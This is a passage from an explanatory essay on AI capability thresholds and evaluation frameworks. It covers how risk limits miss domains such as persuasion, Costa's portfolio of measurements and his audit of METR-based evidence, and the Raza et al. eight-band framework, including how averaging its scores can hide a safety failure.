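Anthropic's reasoning about CB-2 roughly fits this pattern, since a few weaknesses kept Opus 5.5 below the limit despite its strengths. The formula assumes the model works alone. If a skilled criminal needs help only with the first of the four steps in the table, Q is the more dangerous model. An evaluator therefore has to specify who might use the model and what they can already do. OpenAI does this for biology, where the High limit concerns help for novices and the Critical limit includes help for experts.

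### Missing domains and long profiles

A limit has no effect on abilities outside its domain. None of the three levels that OpenAI reported for Astra covers persuasion, so a model exceptionally good at manipulating people could be released without reaching any of them. Harms that cross domains are also easy to miss. If an attacker combined stolen passwords with convincing phone calls to a company's staff, a cybersecurity test with no staff to deceive would miss the phone calls. Developers can also stay under a limit while improving whatever it leaves out, as Nvidia did with its chips.

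Adding dimensions helps with this problem, and Costa proposes a portfolio of measurements instead of a single one. He tried to forecast AI progress from public data and found that he couldn't without strong assumptions. Only seven of his 62 models had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. He then compiled 16 kinds of measurement from 56 other sources, including reliability, safety, human preference, cost and results from real workplaces. He argues that none of them can replace the rest.

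His audit also shows that a long list can rest on narrow evidence. Of the 71 quantitative results in his records, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so an error in its tasks or methods could affect most of them at once. Limits can also go out of date when a test changes. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test and found that a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so anyone who had set a limit in hours would have had to recalculate it.

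An official can't tell what to do from sixteen measurements alone. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) offers a shorter profile with rules attached. Its eight parts are capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, human oversight and efficiency. Each gets a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), with an estimate of uncertainty. An evaluator who has no suitable test for a part marks it "not applicable" instead of giving it zero.

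By default, evaluators report the eight bands without combining them. If a decision requires a summary, they must choose the weights before they see any scores and justify them for the intended use. This prevents them from picking weights that favour a particular model. Raza and colleagues add vetoes for serious failures. For example, if at least 20% of an agent's actions in a test are unsafe, its safety band can't rise above 0, however well it does on other safety tests.

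But the veto applies only to the safety band. A system that scored 0 for safety and 4 for everything else would still average 3.5 with equal weights, halfway between "good" and "excellent". The veto would have to apply to the total or to the decision itself to stop the total from hiding the safety failure. Raza and colleagues haven't yet tested the framework in real deployments, so it is unknown whether officials would act more consistently on eight bands than on one number.
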